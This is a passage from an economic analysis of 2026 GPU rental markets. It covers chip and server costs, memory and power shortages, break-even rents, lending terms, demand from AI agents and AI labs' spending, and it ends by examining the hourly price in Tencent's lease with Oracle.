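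Contracts don't always move less than short-term prices, though. Over the previous winter, one-year H100 contracts had risen while posted on-demand prices stood still.

### Why rents on old chips matter

A cloud company's profits depend heavily on how long its chips keep earning rent. Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, which is called depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over a six-year life and $10,000 a year over a three-year life. A company that assumes six years when its chips last only three overstates its profits.

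Many large cloud companies and neoclouds assumed their chips would have a useful life of six years. In 2025, financial analysts criticised this assumption because they expected each new generation to push down rental prices for the previous one until the old chips were hardly worth running.

Rents for two older chips, the H100 and A100, rose during 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in a later issue of a16z's *Charts of the Week*. The A100 was six years old by November 2026, and Sarı's median on-demand price for it was still $1.94 an hour, about half the H100's. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

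This is good evidence against a steady decline, but it doesn't show that chips hold their value in general. The midpoint for a one-year H100 contract in April 2026, $2.40, was 21% below its level in the first half of 2023. H100 rents had fallen a long way and then partly recovered. B200 rents also rose more than H100 and A100 rents between May and November, so the older chips fell further behind the newer one even as their own rents rose.

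Rental prices did fall for much older chips. Sarı's median for chips from before 2020, such as Nvidia's V100, fell 40% during a shortage, from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. So the critics may have been right that old chips eventually lose most of their value, but too pessimistic about how soon.

An owner who signs a long lease is also betting on how well old chips will hold their rental value. A cloud company that expects rents to fall every year should be glad to fix a low hourly price for five years, because it would otherwise earn even less in the later years. If it expects old chips to keep renting well, it gives up more by accepting that price. When Oracle agreed to about $1.60 an hour, market expectations about future rents were probably changing.

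## What did it cost to buy and install AI chips, and how did that affect rents?

In 2026 a cloud company paid roughly $50,000 to $62,500 for each B200 in a new server. It could recover that over five years by renting the chip out for about $2.20 to $2.60 an hour. Spot rents for the B200 on Ornn's index were in that range in early March and about twice as high by late April. Server prices didn't double in those seven weeks, so higher costs directly explain little of the rise in rents. Their larger effect was to discourage some companies from installing chips, which left customers competing for the ones already running.

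### What Nvidia and the server makers charged

Nvidia sells most of its GPUs to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. These companies add central processors, memory and networking, and sell the finished machine to a cloud company, which may later resell it. Each sale has its own price.

Nvidia's own price is the hardest to find. The company has never published list prices for data-centre GPUs, according to *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026), a collection of other firms' figures by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Almost every purchase price is therefore an estimate or a quote rather than a record of an actual sale.

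Nvidia seems to have kept its prices fairly steady in early 2026 while rents and memory prices soared. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) estimated that the GB300 rack, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips that work as one machine, cost $37.40 per watt of power. They put the rack for Rubin, the next generation, at $38.10 per watt, although it does more than twice as much work per watt. Nvidia could probably have charged a lot more. Nishball and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis and are guessing at Nvidia's motives from outside the company, think it held back to avoid antitrust trouble and to keep customers from switching to rival chips.

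Nvidia's production costs are too low to explain its prices. According to one estimate collected by IntuitionLabs, a B200's materials and manufacturing cost about $6,400, compared with a sale price of at least $30,000.

Nvidia charges different customers about the same price for a GPU but different prices for networking equipment. In SemiAnalysis' survey of cloud providers, a neocloud could pay twice as much as a hyperscaler, such as Amazon or Microsoft, for the same Nvidia switch. In one example, the neocloud's networking cost 94% more and its whole cluster cost 10% more. A neocloud therefore has to charge somewhat higher rent than a hyperscaler to make the same return.

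The table shows what buyers paid in 2026, according to estimates that IntuitionLabs collected. The last column is the price of the whole machine divided by the number of chips in it.

| Chip | One chip | Complete machine | Machine price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $25,000–31,000 | $250,000–320,000 (8 chips) | $31,000–40,000 |
| H200 | $30,000–55,000 | $320,000–420,000 (8 chips) | $40,000–52,500 |
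| B200 | $30,000–50,000 | $400,000–500,000 (8 chips) | $50,000–62,500 |
| B300 | about $53,000 | $300,000–350,000 (8 chips) | $37,500–44,000 |
| GB300 | no separate price | $3.0–6.5 million (72 chips) | $42,000–90,000 |

The two B300 estimates can't both be right, because eight chips at $53,000 each would cost $424,000 before counting the rest of the server. The server estimate is less plausible, since it would make a B300 server cheaper than a B200 server.

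The best estimate for a GB300 rack is probably $5.0 million to buy and $5.7 million installed, because it comes from an August analysis of purchase orders. The installed price is about $79,000 per chip.

Most of these prices are snapshots, so they show little about how prices moved within the year. The H200 was cheaper than when it came out. Server makers charged $40,000 to $48,000 for one in late 2024 and $32,000 to $40,000 in 2026. The B200 became more expensive. Its list price was $30,000 to $40,000 for buyers of full servers, but buyers who needed chips during the shortage got quotes of $45,000 to $50,000.

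### Resale prices

Second-hand GPUs got more expensive in early 2026. Barkr, a firm that values loan collateral, publishes a resale price index that compares each chip model only with itself. The index rose from 105.5 in December 2025 to 118.2 in March 2026, a gain of 12%, according to Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). About two thirds of that increase came in March.

Barkr argues that the resale and rental markets have diverged, since resale prices were at a record while H100 rents were 60% to 70% below their 2024 peak. That conclusion depends heavily on the starting date. Both rose over the winter of 2025–26, and one-year H100 rents rose considerably more than resale prices.

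The direction of Barkr's index is more believable than its price levels. The firm put a used H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 in April, while other estimates in IntuitionLabs' collection range from $6,000 to $28,000. Barkr also put used A100s at $10,000 to $15,000, but a new one cost about $12,500 in 2020, and six-year-old chips are unlikely to sell for their original price. Barkr relies partly on sellers' listings, which may be too high, and it benefits commercially if lenders see GPUs as stable collateral.

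Some of the spread reflects real differences in value, though. Barkr found that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times faster than single cards, which need a compatible machine. A server already running in a building with secure power is also worth more than an identical one in a warehouse, because the buyer can rent it out immediately.

### How the memory shortage reached rents

AI servers need a lot of DRAM, the memory that holds data while a computer is working on it. High-bandwidth memory, the DRAM that sits right next to the GPU, now makes up 30% to 40% of the cost of building an AI chip, up from under 20% two generations ago. The server's central processors use either ordinary server DRAM (DDR5) or the low-power kind also used in phones (LPDDR5).

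The shortage pushed up GPU rents in four steps.

First, memory makers ran out of spare capacity. DRAM factories were running at more than 90% of capacity by spring, and phone and server makers were competing for the same output. New factories take years to build. SemiAnalysis estimated that first-quarter 2026 contract prices were heading for about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5.

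Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. They often quote a price months before they deliver, so they lose money if memory gets more expensive in the meantime. A larger margin protects them against that loss, and buyers who badly want servers will usually pay the higher price.

Higher server prices cut the profits cloud companies could expect from new installations. Suppose an eight-GPU server cost $350,000, of which $10,000 was DDR5. If DDR5 becomes five times as expensive, the server maker's costs rise by $40,000. If the maker raises its price by $60,000 to be safe, each GPU's share of the price goes from $43,750 to $51,250, up 17%. A cloud company that has already agreed a five-year rent with a customer can't pass that increase on.

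Finally, some cloud companies delayed or dropped installations, which kept chips off the rental market just as customers were booking the last spare capacity. H100 owners benefited the most. They had bought their memory years earlier at the old price, and could now charge higher rents because new competitors were late.

SemiAnalysis didn't give a number for the delayed or cancelled installations, so the size of the effect is unknown. Barkr provides a little independent support, as it found that the Blackwell chips reaching the resale market in early 2026 came mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases. Some buyers had evidently changed their minds, though not necessarily because of memory.

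Rent increases could also lead to further increases. When rents rose, neoclouds hurried to order hardware before it got more expensive, and their orders made it scarcer.

Memory was likely to get more expensive in the second half of the year. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that Nvidia had paid about $8 a gigabyte in the first quarter for the memory modules in its racks. They forecast that the price would pass $13 by the end of the year, a rise of more than 60%.

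But the cost of a GB300 rack doesn't seem to have risen much by August. SemiAnalysis' spring figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts per GB300 chip, or $78,000 per chip at $37.40 per watt, while the August purchase orders imply $79,000. The two sources may not count the same equipment, but a large increase should have been visible. Nvidia had reportedly secured much of its memory under long-term agreements, which would have protected its racks from rising memory prices better than servers whose makers bought memory at current prices.

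### Factories, waiting times and electricity

Memory and chip manufacturing were both bottlenecks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had too little capacity for its most advanced processes. In the same article, Nishball and colleagues expected demand for TSMC's 3-nanometre process to exceed what its factories could make in the second half of 2026. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon's chip unit were competing for that capacity. The shortage held back Rubin more than Blackwell, which uses an older process. Advanced packaging then joins the finished processors to their high-bandwidth memory, and few factories can do it at scale.

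TSMC barely raised its prices during this shortage, even though it was sold out. It had to ration its output some other way, so buyers of AI chips had to wait.

Baseten's chief executive said in June that an order of 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive, according to Wallstreetcn. A GPU lender's blog post, *AI GPU Financing in 2026*, put the wait at 12 to 18 months for the B200 but only two to three months for a standard H100 order. The lender profits when buyers feel rushed, but its B200 figure is close to Baseten's.

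Buyers who couldn't wait paid an extra $10,000 to $20,000 per B200 on the resale market, according to the same post. The premium was often worth paying, because a B200 that arrived a year early and rented for $5.00 an hour, 90% of the time, would bring in about $39,000 that year. In this market, high rents were pushing up chip prices, whereas people usually say that chip costs drive rents.

Electricity was the other common cause of delay. Barkr estimated that about half of the data centres planned for 2026 were late because of the electricity grid or shortages of things other than GPUs. In the most crowded areas, the typical wait for a grid connection was five to seven years. In the autumn, Oracle sent the developer of its New Mexico data centre a force majeure notice because of delays to the power supply. Such a notice is a claim that events outside the sender's control excuse it from a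 contract.

Analysts disagreed about which shortage mattered most. Barkr thought power had replaced chips as the main limit in 2025. In *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote that the main limit had been data centres in 2025 and chips in early 2026, and that money was becoming one of the biggest limits by July.

Resale prices rose in March and buyers paid extra for fast delivery, which supports the view that chips were scarce in the spring. If there had been plenty of chips but too little power, companies with nowhere to plug in their GPUs would have sold them cheaply while rents stayed high.

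### The rent an owner needs to break even

The break-even rent is the hourly price at which an owner just recovers the cost of buying, financing and running a chip:

rent = (P × a) / (8,760 × u) + running cost per hour

a = i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n)

- P is the installed cost per chip.
- i is the yearly cost of the money that paid for it, as a blend of the interest on loans and the return that the owners want.
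- n is the number of years over which the owner has to recover the cost.
- u is the share of hours in which a customer rents the chip. A year has 8,760 hours.
- a turns the purchase price into equal yearly payments, as with a mortgage.

To recover the price of a $50,000 chip over five years at a financing cost of 10%, its owner has to earn $13,190 a year from it (a is 0.264). If the chip is rented 90% of the time, or 7,884 hours a year, that is $1.67 an hour. At a financing cost of 15%, it is $1.89. Tencent's rent of about $1.60 an hour would not cover either amount, even before Oracle paid for electricity.

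The August analysis of GB300 racks estimated that running each rack costs another $240,000 to $410,000 a year, or 42 to 72 cents per rented GPU-hour. The next table assumes 50 cents and changes one input at a time.

| Case | Break-even rent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 chip, 10% financing, five years, rented 90% of the time | $2.17 | |
| Financing cost of 15% | $2.39 | +10% |
| Chip costs $60,000 | $2.51 | +15% |
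| Rented 60% of the time | $3.01 | +38% |
| Three years to recover the cost | $3.05 | +40% |

The last two rows matter most, and both depend on future demand. An owner who rents out their chips only 60% of the time is far worse off than one whose cost of capital is five percentage points higher. A neocloud may therefore accept a low hourly rate in exchange for a five-year contract, which removes both uncertainties.

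The formula leaves out the chip's resale value. If the owner could sell the chip for $10,000 after five years, the break-even rent at 10% would fall by 21 cents.

Published cost figures sometimes leave out financing. The August analysis put the cost of a GB300 at $2.60 to $2.90 per rented hour, which closely matches the installed price spread evenly over five years plus running costs, with no interest or profit. A company that built a GB300 cluster and rented out each chip at $2.75 an hour would only recover what it spent on building and running the cluster. To cover financing as well, it would have to charge about $3.22 an hour at a financing cost of 10%, or about $3.57 at 15%.

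### Why costs don't fix the rent on installed chips

Companies install chips only if they expect to earn at least the break-even rent, so costs determine the lowest rent at which they will add supply. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May that a neocloud would need to charge at least $4.92 an hour for a Rubin chip on a five-year contract, with 15% paid upfront, to earn the 15.6% a year typical of GB300 projects.

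They also estimated a ceiling of $12.25. At that rent, a Rubin chip would provide no more computing per dollar than a GB300, so customers would have no reason to switch. Where the actual rent fell between $4.92 and $12.25 would depend on how scarce the chips were. A neocloud that charged $8.00 would earn about 38% a year.

Once the chip is running, its purchase price no longer sets a minimum rent. The owner has already spent the $50,000 and can't get it back by leaving the chip idle. If running the chip costs 50 cents an hour and the best offer is $1.00, the owner should take it, even though breaking even on the purchase requires $2.17. The owner will keep renting out the chip at any rent above 50 cents, but nobody will buy another one like it while rents are below $2.17.

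High rents can last for similar reasons. When rents rise far above break-even, cloud companies order more chips, but the chips take a year or more to arrive. Until then, customers bid for a fixed number of machines, and the rent goes as high as they will pay.

The B200's rent moved through most of this range in the spring. At the typical server price of $56,000 per chip, the break-even rent is about $2.37 with financing at 10%. In early March the B200 rented for $2.31 on Ornn's index, so someone who bought one to rent out at spot prices would have fallen slightly short of breaking even. By late April the same chip rented for $4.95, while the owner's costs had hardly changed.

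Rents also fell in November despite the cost of buying and installing chips, and sellers of Nvidia servers had unsold stock, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

### How much lenders financed, and at what price

Most neoclouds buy their chips largely with borrowed money. In July, Nishball and colleagues put the usual loan at 70% to 80% of the chips' value. CoreWeave's $2.3 billion loan in 2023, one of the first large loans secured on GPUs, reportedly covered a similar share, about 70%, according to Wing's *How the GPU Became Collateral*.

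The interest rate depends more on who is renting the chips than on the chips. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan for a project that Meta guaranteed, and about 10% on bonds with no such guarantee. Wing found the same pattern in CoreWeave's other loans, where the rate was 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark when the customer was a hyperscaler and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it when the customer was weaker, for broadly the same hardware.

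Few lenders will finance a cluster for a customer who wants chips for only a year. This hurts small customers such as startups, even those with plenty of cash. By July, only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some asked for the whole contract value upfront, which effectively put the customer in the lender's place.

Nvidia also offers guarantees, promising a neocloud a minimum rent for six years in return for part of whatever the neocloud earns above that. In one of SemiAnalysis' examples, Nvidia guarantees $3.68 an hour for the first year and the neocloud finds customers at $6.75. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, which leaves the neocloud with $5.52. The neocloud earns less than it would without the guarantee, but it might not have got the loan otherwise.

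In August Nvidia arranged for six Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for its customers' projects. For some projects, Nvidia might also guarantee part of the chips' resale value, covering up to 25% of the deal, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026). Banks and investors thought the chips were worth less as collateral than Nvidia did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026).

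Credit got noticeably tighter in the autumn:

- AI companies and their suppliers borrowed much less. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put global AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September.
- Bond investors wanted better terms. 董, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, relayed reporting by The Information that all four high-yield data-centre bonds since July had sold at a discount of some kind, compared with three of the ten biggest in the previous twelve months. One of the four was for a data centre that Meta would use.
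- The Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and investors expected another increase soon, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*.
- By 9 November, after a sharp fall in technology shares, some banks were reluctant to finance more AI deals even with a guarantee from a big technology company, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026).

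Of these, the Federal Reserve's increase affects rents the least. One extra percentage point of financing cost adds about four cents to the break-even rent of a $50,000 chip.

### Did smaller loans push up rents?

One argument from November 2026 is that rents rose partly because lenders would finance only 50% of a chip purchase, down from 80%. The 80% agrees with SemiAnalysis' range for July. The 50% is much less certain, because it would be well below even the share financed by CoreWeave's 2023 loan. Reports of tighter credit support the claim that lenders cut the share more than they support the 50% figure.

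A smaller loan makes a chip more expensive to finance because the owner has to put in more of its own money, on which it expects a higher return than lenders do. If lenders charge 6.7% and the owner wants 23.3%, the blended cost is 10% with an 80% loan and 15% with a 50% loan. Moving from the larger loan to the smaller one raises the break-even rent for the $50,000 chip by 10%, from $2.17 to $2.39.

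SemiAnalysis estimated an effect of about the same size. In its model, if a neocloud's borrowing cost rose from 5.6% to 10%, its pre-tax profit margin would fall from 14.8% to 5.4%, and it would have to raise the rent it charges by 11% to restore the margin.

B200 spot rents rose 28% between May and November, so even if owners could pass on the full 10% cost increase, nearly two thirds of the rise would be unexplained. Rents on two-year contracts rose only 14%, and higher costs are a more plausible explanation there, since a company negotiating a two-year rent may well consider what its next cluster will cost.

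The more serious effect of smaller loans is that companies can buy fewer chips. A neocloud with $100 million of its own can buy $500 million worth of chips if loans cover 80% of the price, but only $200 million worth if they cover 50%. Unless it finds more money elsewhere, its purchases fall by 60%. Cuts that large could easily raise rents by more than 10%.

They couldn't have done so by November, though. Waiting times were 12 to 15 months, so chips that a neocloud failed to order in September 2026 would have arrived in late 2027. A neocloud that couldn't pay for chips already on order would have affected supply sooner, but someone else could have bought those chips. Hyperscalers, which expected to invest about $700 billion in 2026, pay for much of their equipment out of their own earnings. 董 also noted that no major deal had collapsed by early October.

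The timing doesn't fit the earlier rent increases either. B200 rents rose fastest in March and April, and investors still bought $113 billion of AI debt in June.

Lenders may have cut their loans from 80% to 50% of a chip's price simply because they expected rents to fall. They generally want a project's income, after running costs, to be at least 1.3 times its loan payments. Under that rule, a lender who expects the same $50,000 chip to rent for $2.00 an hour can lend about $37,300, or 75% of the price, over five years at 7%. If the lender expects only $1.50 an hour, the loan shrinks to about $24,900, or 50%.

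## Why did demand for rented chips grow so fast?

Demand for rented chips probably grew mostly because people began giving long tasks to agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps using tools such as a web browser. An agent can process hundreds of times as much text as a chatbot answering one question. Customers made the shortage worse by keeping chips they weren't fully using, because they feared they wouldn't be able to rent them again.

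### Why agents need more computing than chat

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A chatbot reads a question and writes an answer, while an agent fixing a bug reads the code, edits it, runs a test, reads the result and tries again. The model has no memory of earlier steps, so each step has to include the whole history of the task, which keeps getting longer.

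*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex. The average session ran the model 84 times, with about 154,000 tokens of input each time. Other kinds of agents also run the model many times. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington et al., 2026) measured an average of 39.5 runs per task for Open Deep Research, in which one agent splits a research question among several others.

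The TraceLab developers used agents for their own research, so they may be unusually heavy users. But *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) found a similar pattern in commercial traffic, where the median request had 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of input and only 200 to 500 of output.

Most of an agent's input is text that the model has already processed. Providers cache the results and reload them, which takes much less computation than processing the text again. In TraceLab, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache.

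Suppose one user asks a chatbot a 500-token question and gets a 500-token answer. Another asks an agent to fix a bug, which takes it ten steps. The agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each step it writes 200 tokens and its history grows by 2,000, so it reads 38,000 tokens at the tenth step. The table uses the prices Sacra's *Anthropic* gives for Claude Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and assumes cached input costs a tenth as much as new input.

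| | Chat question | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 | 10 |
| New input tokens | 500 | 38,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 252,000 |
| Output tokens | 500 | 2,000 |
| All tokens | 1,000 | 292,000 |
| Price | 1.2 cents | 29.3 cents |

The agent uses 292 times as many tokens as the chat question but costs only 24 times as much. Price is a rough guide to how much work the chips do, but a better one here than token counts. Running five such agents at once costs over 100 times as much as the chat question.

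Published estimates of how many more tokens agents use than chats vary widely. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. In June 2025, Anthropic put the multiple at about 4 for a single agent and 15 for several working together, in a passage quoted by the blogger Willison. These figures cover different tasks and may treat cached tokens differently, which can change the results greatly. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), agents read 54 to 560 times as many tokens as they wrote, but only 1.5 to 7.3 times as many when cached input is left out.

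The number of agents is also a poor guide to token use. According to Sacra, Anthropic reported in September that about 950 Claude agents had used 210 million tokens in 21 hours of biological research. Sixteen average TraceLab sessions would use about as many.

Agents also take up memory while they wait. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of traffic from three deployed agents and found that sessions spent far more time idle than running, while the system kept their history ready for use. Providers can move some of that history to cheaper memory outside the GPU. The rest leaves less room on the GPU for other users, which makes chips with a lot of memory, such as the H200, more attractive.

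However, more tokens don't always require more chips. Nishball and colleagues found that better software alone raised a B300's output on one model from about 1,000 tokens per second to about 14,000. A provider that got the full benefit could serve ten times as many tokens with fewer chips. AI companies' spending on computing is therefore a more reliable sign of the growth in agents than the number of tokens they processed.

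### Video, images and open-weight models

SemiAnalysis also names image and video generation as a major driver of demand in early 2026, citing ByteDance's video model Seedance and Google's image model Nano Banana. Users rarely accept the first image or clip, so one finished video can take many attempts. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many chips this took. Google runs its models on chips it designs itself, so Nano Banana probably added little directly to demand for rented Nvidia GPUs.

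Open-weight models had a more direct effect on the rental market. Anyone can download them, so a company can run one on rented chips or pay a host such as Baseten or Fireworks to run it. These hosts rent from neoclouds, often on term contracts, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic run most of their models on capacity they reserved years ahead. SemiAnalysis attributes the long waits for Blackwell chips in spring partly to strong demand for open-weight models.

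These models can also be very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If each takes up one byte, the parameters alone fill the memory of 20 H200s or 35 H100s, and processing text requires more.

### What the AI companies' accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The figures come from the amended registration statement it filed on 2 November ahead of its stock market listing. Rijo (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

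Most of this growth came from people using the models more. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%.

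But Anthropic's revenue growth overstates how much more computing it needed. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while its computing costs were 4.3 times as high. Some of that spending was on chips designed by Google and Amazon, which are not in the GPU rental indices.

Anthropic's third-quarter spending is the clearest sign of a shortage. Its computing costs rose 77%, much faster than revenue, to $9.9 billion. About half of that, $5.0 billion, was for short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic had planned for a lot of growth but still had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

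Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which it blamed mainly on this short-term computing and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The filing doesn't include the premium Anthropic paid for short-term capacity. If that capacity cost 13% more than under long contracts, the extra cost would equal the loss. But without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even after paying the premium.

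Much of the short-term capacity may have come from one supplier. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's filing lists an unnamed customer that paid it $5.03 billion in the quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. The two amounts nearly match, though neither company's filing connects them. SpaceX rents Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic, so if the match is right, one of the largest short-term deals of the year had a private price that the public indices would probably have missed.

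OpenAI was short of chips too. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in April that it was passing up projects because it didn't have enough computing power, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tunguz quoted. Her statement is useful evidence because revenue doesn't measure the demand a company had to turn away. But a company raising money for data centres has an incentive to talk about shortages.

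AI labs also paid for chips with money from investors. Anthropic announced a $65 billion investment round in May, according to Sacra. That was more than five times its second-quarter revenue. SemiAnalysis counts fundraising by Anthropic, OpenAI and newer labs among the causes of the shortage. Demand that depends on investors can disappear faster than demand from paying customers, because a lab that fails to raise its next round has to cut spending even if its models are popular.

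### Chips that customers rented but didn't use

Customers rent some chips to use and others in case they can't find any later. Rental data doesn't show which chips are in use, because providers count a rented chip as occupied whether it runs all day or sits idle. In early 2026, several habits left fewer chips for new customers, even where nobody was doing more computing.

AI labs renewed contracts for their H100s and H200s while they waited for their large Blackwell clusters to come online. These renewals could leave far fewer chips for newcomers. For example, if contracts on 100 chips end each month and customers renew 90% of them instead of half, newcomers can rent 10 chips instead of 50, though the number of chips in use hasn't changed.

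On-demand customers normally return their chips when a job is done, but SemiAnalysis found that they too kept them, even after prices rose.

Keeping rented chips while they sit idle can be sensible. For example, a startup might have 64 H100s at $2.50 per chip per hour and not need them again for three weeks. Keeping them would cost about $81,000. If it gives them up and can't find others in time, a product delay will cost it $200,000. When chips are scarce and the chance of failing to find any is 50%, the expected loss is $100,000, so the startup should keep them, even if the rent rises to $3.00 and three idle weeks cost about $97,000. When chips are plentiful and the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $10,000, so it should give them up.

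Each customer that hoards idle chips makes chips harder for others to find, which gives the others a reason to hoard too. This hoarding can also end quickly, because once customers believe they can get chips when they need them, many could release their spare ones at about the same time. Rents could then fall even if people are using AI as much as ever.

Customers also booked chips ahead, so by spring newcomers faced a shortage even of chips that weren't yet running. Some of these bookings were for work that customers already had, and others were for growth they only hoped for.

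By contrast, a company that sublets part of its cluster puts idle chips back on the market, though it may add a markup. Subletting also suggests that some customers had rented more chips than they needed.

SemiAnalysis doesn't estimate how many rented chips were idle. Anthropic's contracts give some idea of how far ahead a large buyer will commit. By its 10 November filing, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It expected to pay $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months from the end of September, about 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter computing costs. Its customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

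Anthropic must pay some of these bills even if it uses less than it expected, as Zinner (2026) pointed out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. But the total overstates what it is certain to pay, because $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in obligations listed in the 2 November filing could be terminated or depended on conditions such as a supplier finding finance.

The $5.0 billion of short-term computing looks much more like an immediate need than insurance, because Anthropic paid extra for it and planned to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity.

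### Did new models cause the price jumps?

Venture capitalist Tunguz argued in April that new AI models drive up chip rents. He marked the dates of model releases on a chart of B200 prices and found that every major release since September 2025 had come before or during a price jump. He reasoned that newer models need newer chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, can take in longer texts and so needs more memory. Tunguz accepted that the correlation was imperfect and that changes in supply also mattered.

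The chart is weak evidence, because major releases are so frequent that almost any jump will come soon after one. Suppose AI companies release a major model every 20 days, and a jump counts as a match if it comes within two weeks after a release. Then a jump on 70% of days would count as a match. If prices jumped three times for unrelated reasons, all three jumps would match about a third of the time.

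The dates also weaken the argument. Tunguz reported a Blackwell price of $4.08 ten days before OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 on 23 April. If that price is comparable with Ornn's, about two thirds of the rise from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April had happened by the time of Tunguz's report. OpenAI may have rented chips to prepare for the launch, but then the chart should mark when it rented them. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, the B200's price on Silicon Data's index was flat from 9 December to 6 January.

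On Ornn's index, H200 rents rose by a larger percentage between January and October than rents for the newer B200, although B200 rents rose faster in spring. If newer models needed newer chips, B200 rents should have risen more over the whole period.

Releases may still matter, because a better model attracts more users, and the company that runs it may then outbid others for spare chips. A fair test would list the releases in advance, fix the length of the window after each one, and check whether prices rise more after releases than after randomly chosen dates. It would also need to account for deliveries of new chips, since a company may wait to launch a model until it has enough chips to run it.

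### How much more could customers pay?

SemiAnalysis argued in spring that chip rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. If AI tools are worth 5 to 10 times what they cost, customers should keep paying when prices go up. The argument holds for customers with returns that high. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. If its computing costs doubled and it passed on the whole increase, its prices would rise 58%, and a customer who had been getting 5 times the cost in value would still get 3.2 times.

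But the published examples come from SemiAnalysis itself, which is not a typical customer. Its spending on tokens had reached about 30% of what it pays its employees, and each employee used nearly 5 billion tokens a month on average. Nishball and colleagues measured the return by comparing the cost of the tokens with the cost of equivalent human labour. That comparison is reasonable for work the firm would otherwise have paid people to do. But the firm couldn't have done some of the work before, and for that work the cost of human labour is a poor measure of value.

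A company can also earn a high average return on AI while using it for a lot of work that is barely worthwhile. Suppose it spends $100 on each of four tasks, worth $1,000, $500, $200 and $120. The average return is about 4.6 times the cost. If prices rise by 30%, the last task costs $130 and is no longer worth doing, so the company cuts its use by a quarter even though AI is still worth far more than it costs overall.

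Many users can cut back within days, because they pay for what they use and can usually stop at any time, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Some organisations have already done so because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Others could use fewer tokens for the same work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that more careful instructions substantially reduced token use on some coding tasks, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agents that used more tokens didn't succeed more often.

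Companies that rent chips adjust more slowly. Anthropic can move work between Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips, but the software for this took years of investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Most smaller companies can't do this, and Google's and Amazon's chips were in short supply too. Long contracts also keep AI companies paying for chips after their customers have cut back, although either side can end the SpaceX deals on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in early 2027.

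SemiAnalysis called demand relatively insensitive to price only "for now", and its evidence doesn't support much more than that. If users cut back, rental contracts would be slow to reflect it. AI companies would first have more idle chips, then sublet some or let short contracts lapse, and only later sign fewer long leases.

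## Was Tencent's price high or low?

Tencent's price was low compared with most published rents, but roughly normal for a five-year lease on Hopper chips. If Oracle was supplying Blackwells, the price was cheap. The hourly rate comes from a single division:

$7 billion / (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.60 per GPU-hour

The hourly rate is approximate because both inputs are rounded. If "about $7 billion" could mean $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion, and "about 100,000" could mean 90,000 to 110,000, the rate is between $1.35 and $1.90 per chip. The calculation also assumes that the whole sum paid for chips. If a tenth of it paid for storage and support, the rate for the chips alone is $1.44 an hour.

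### Where the 43% came from

Downing's claim that $1.60 is 43% below the standard H100 rent implies a standard rent of about $2.80. This is close to what neoclouds were earning on H100s when the article came out in early October. The arithmetic is fine, but Downing compares a five-year lease with much shorter rentals and assumes that Tencent was getting H100s.

Other yardsticks give very different discounts:

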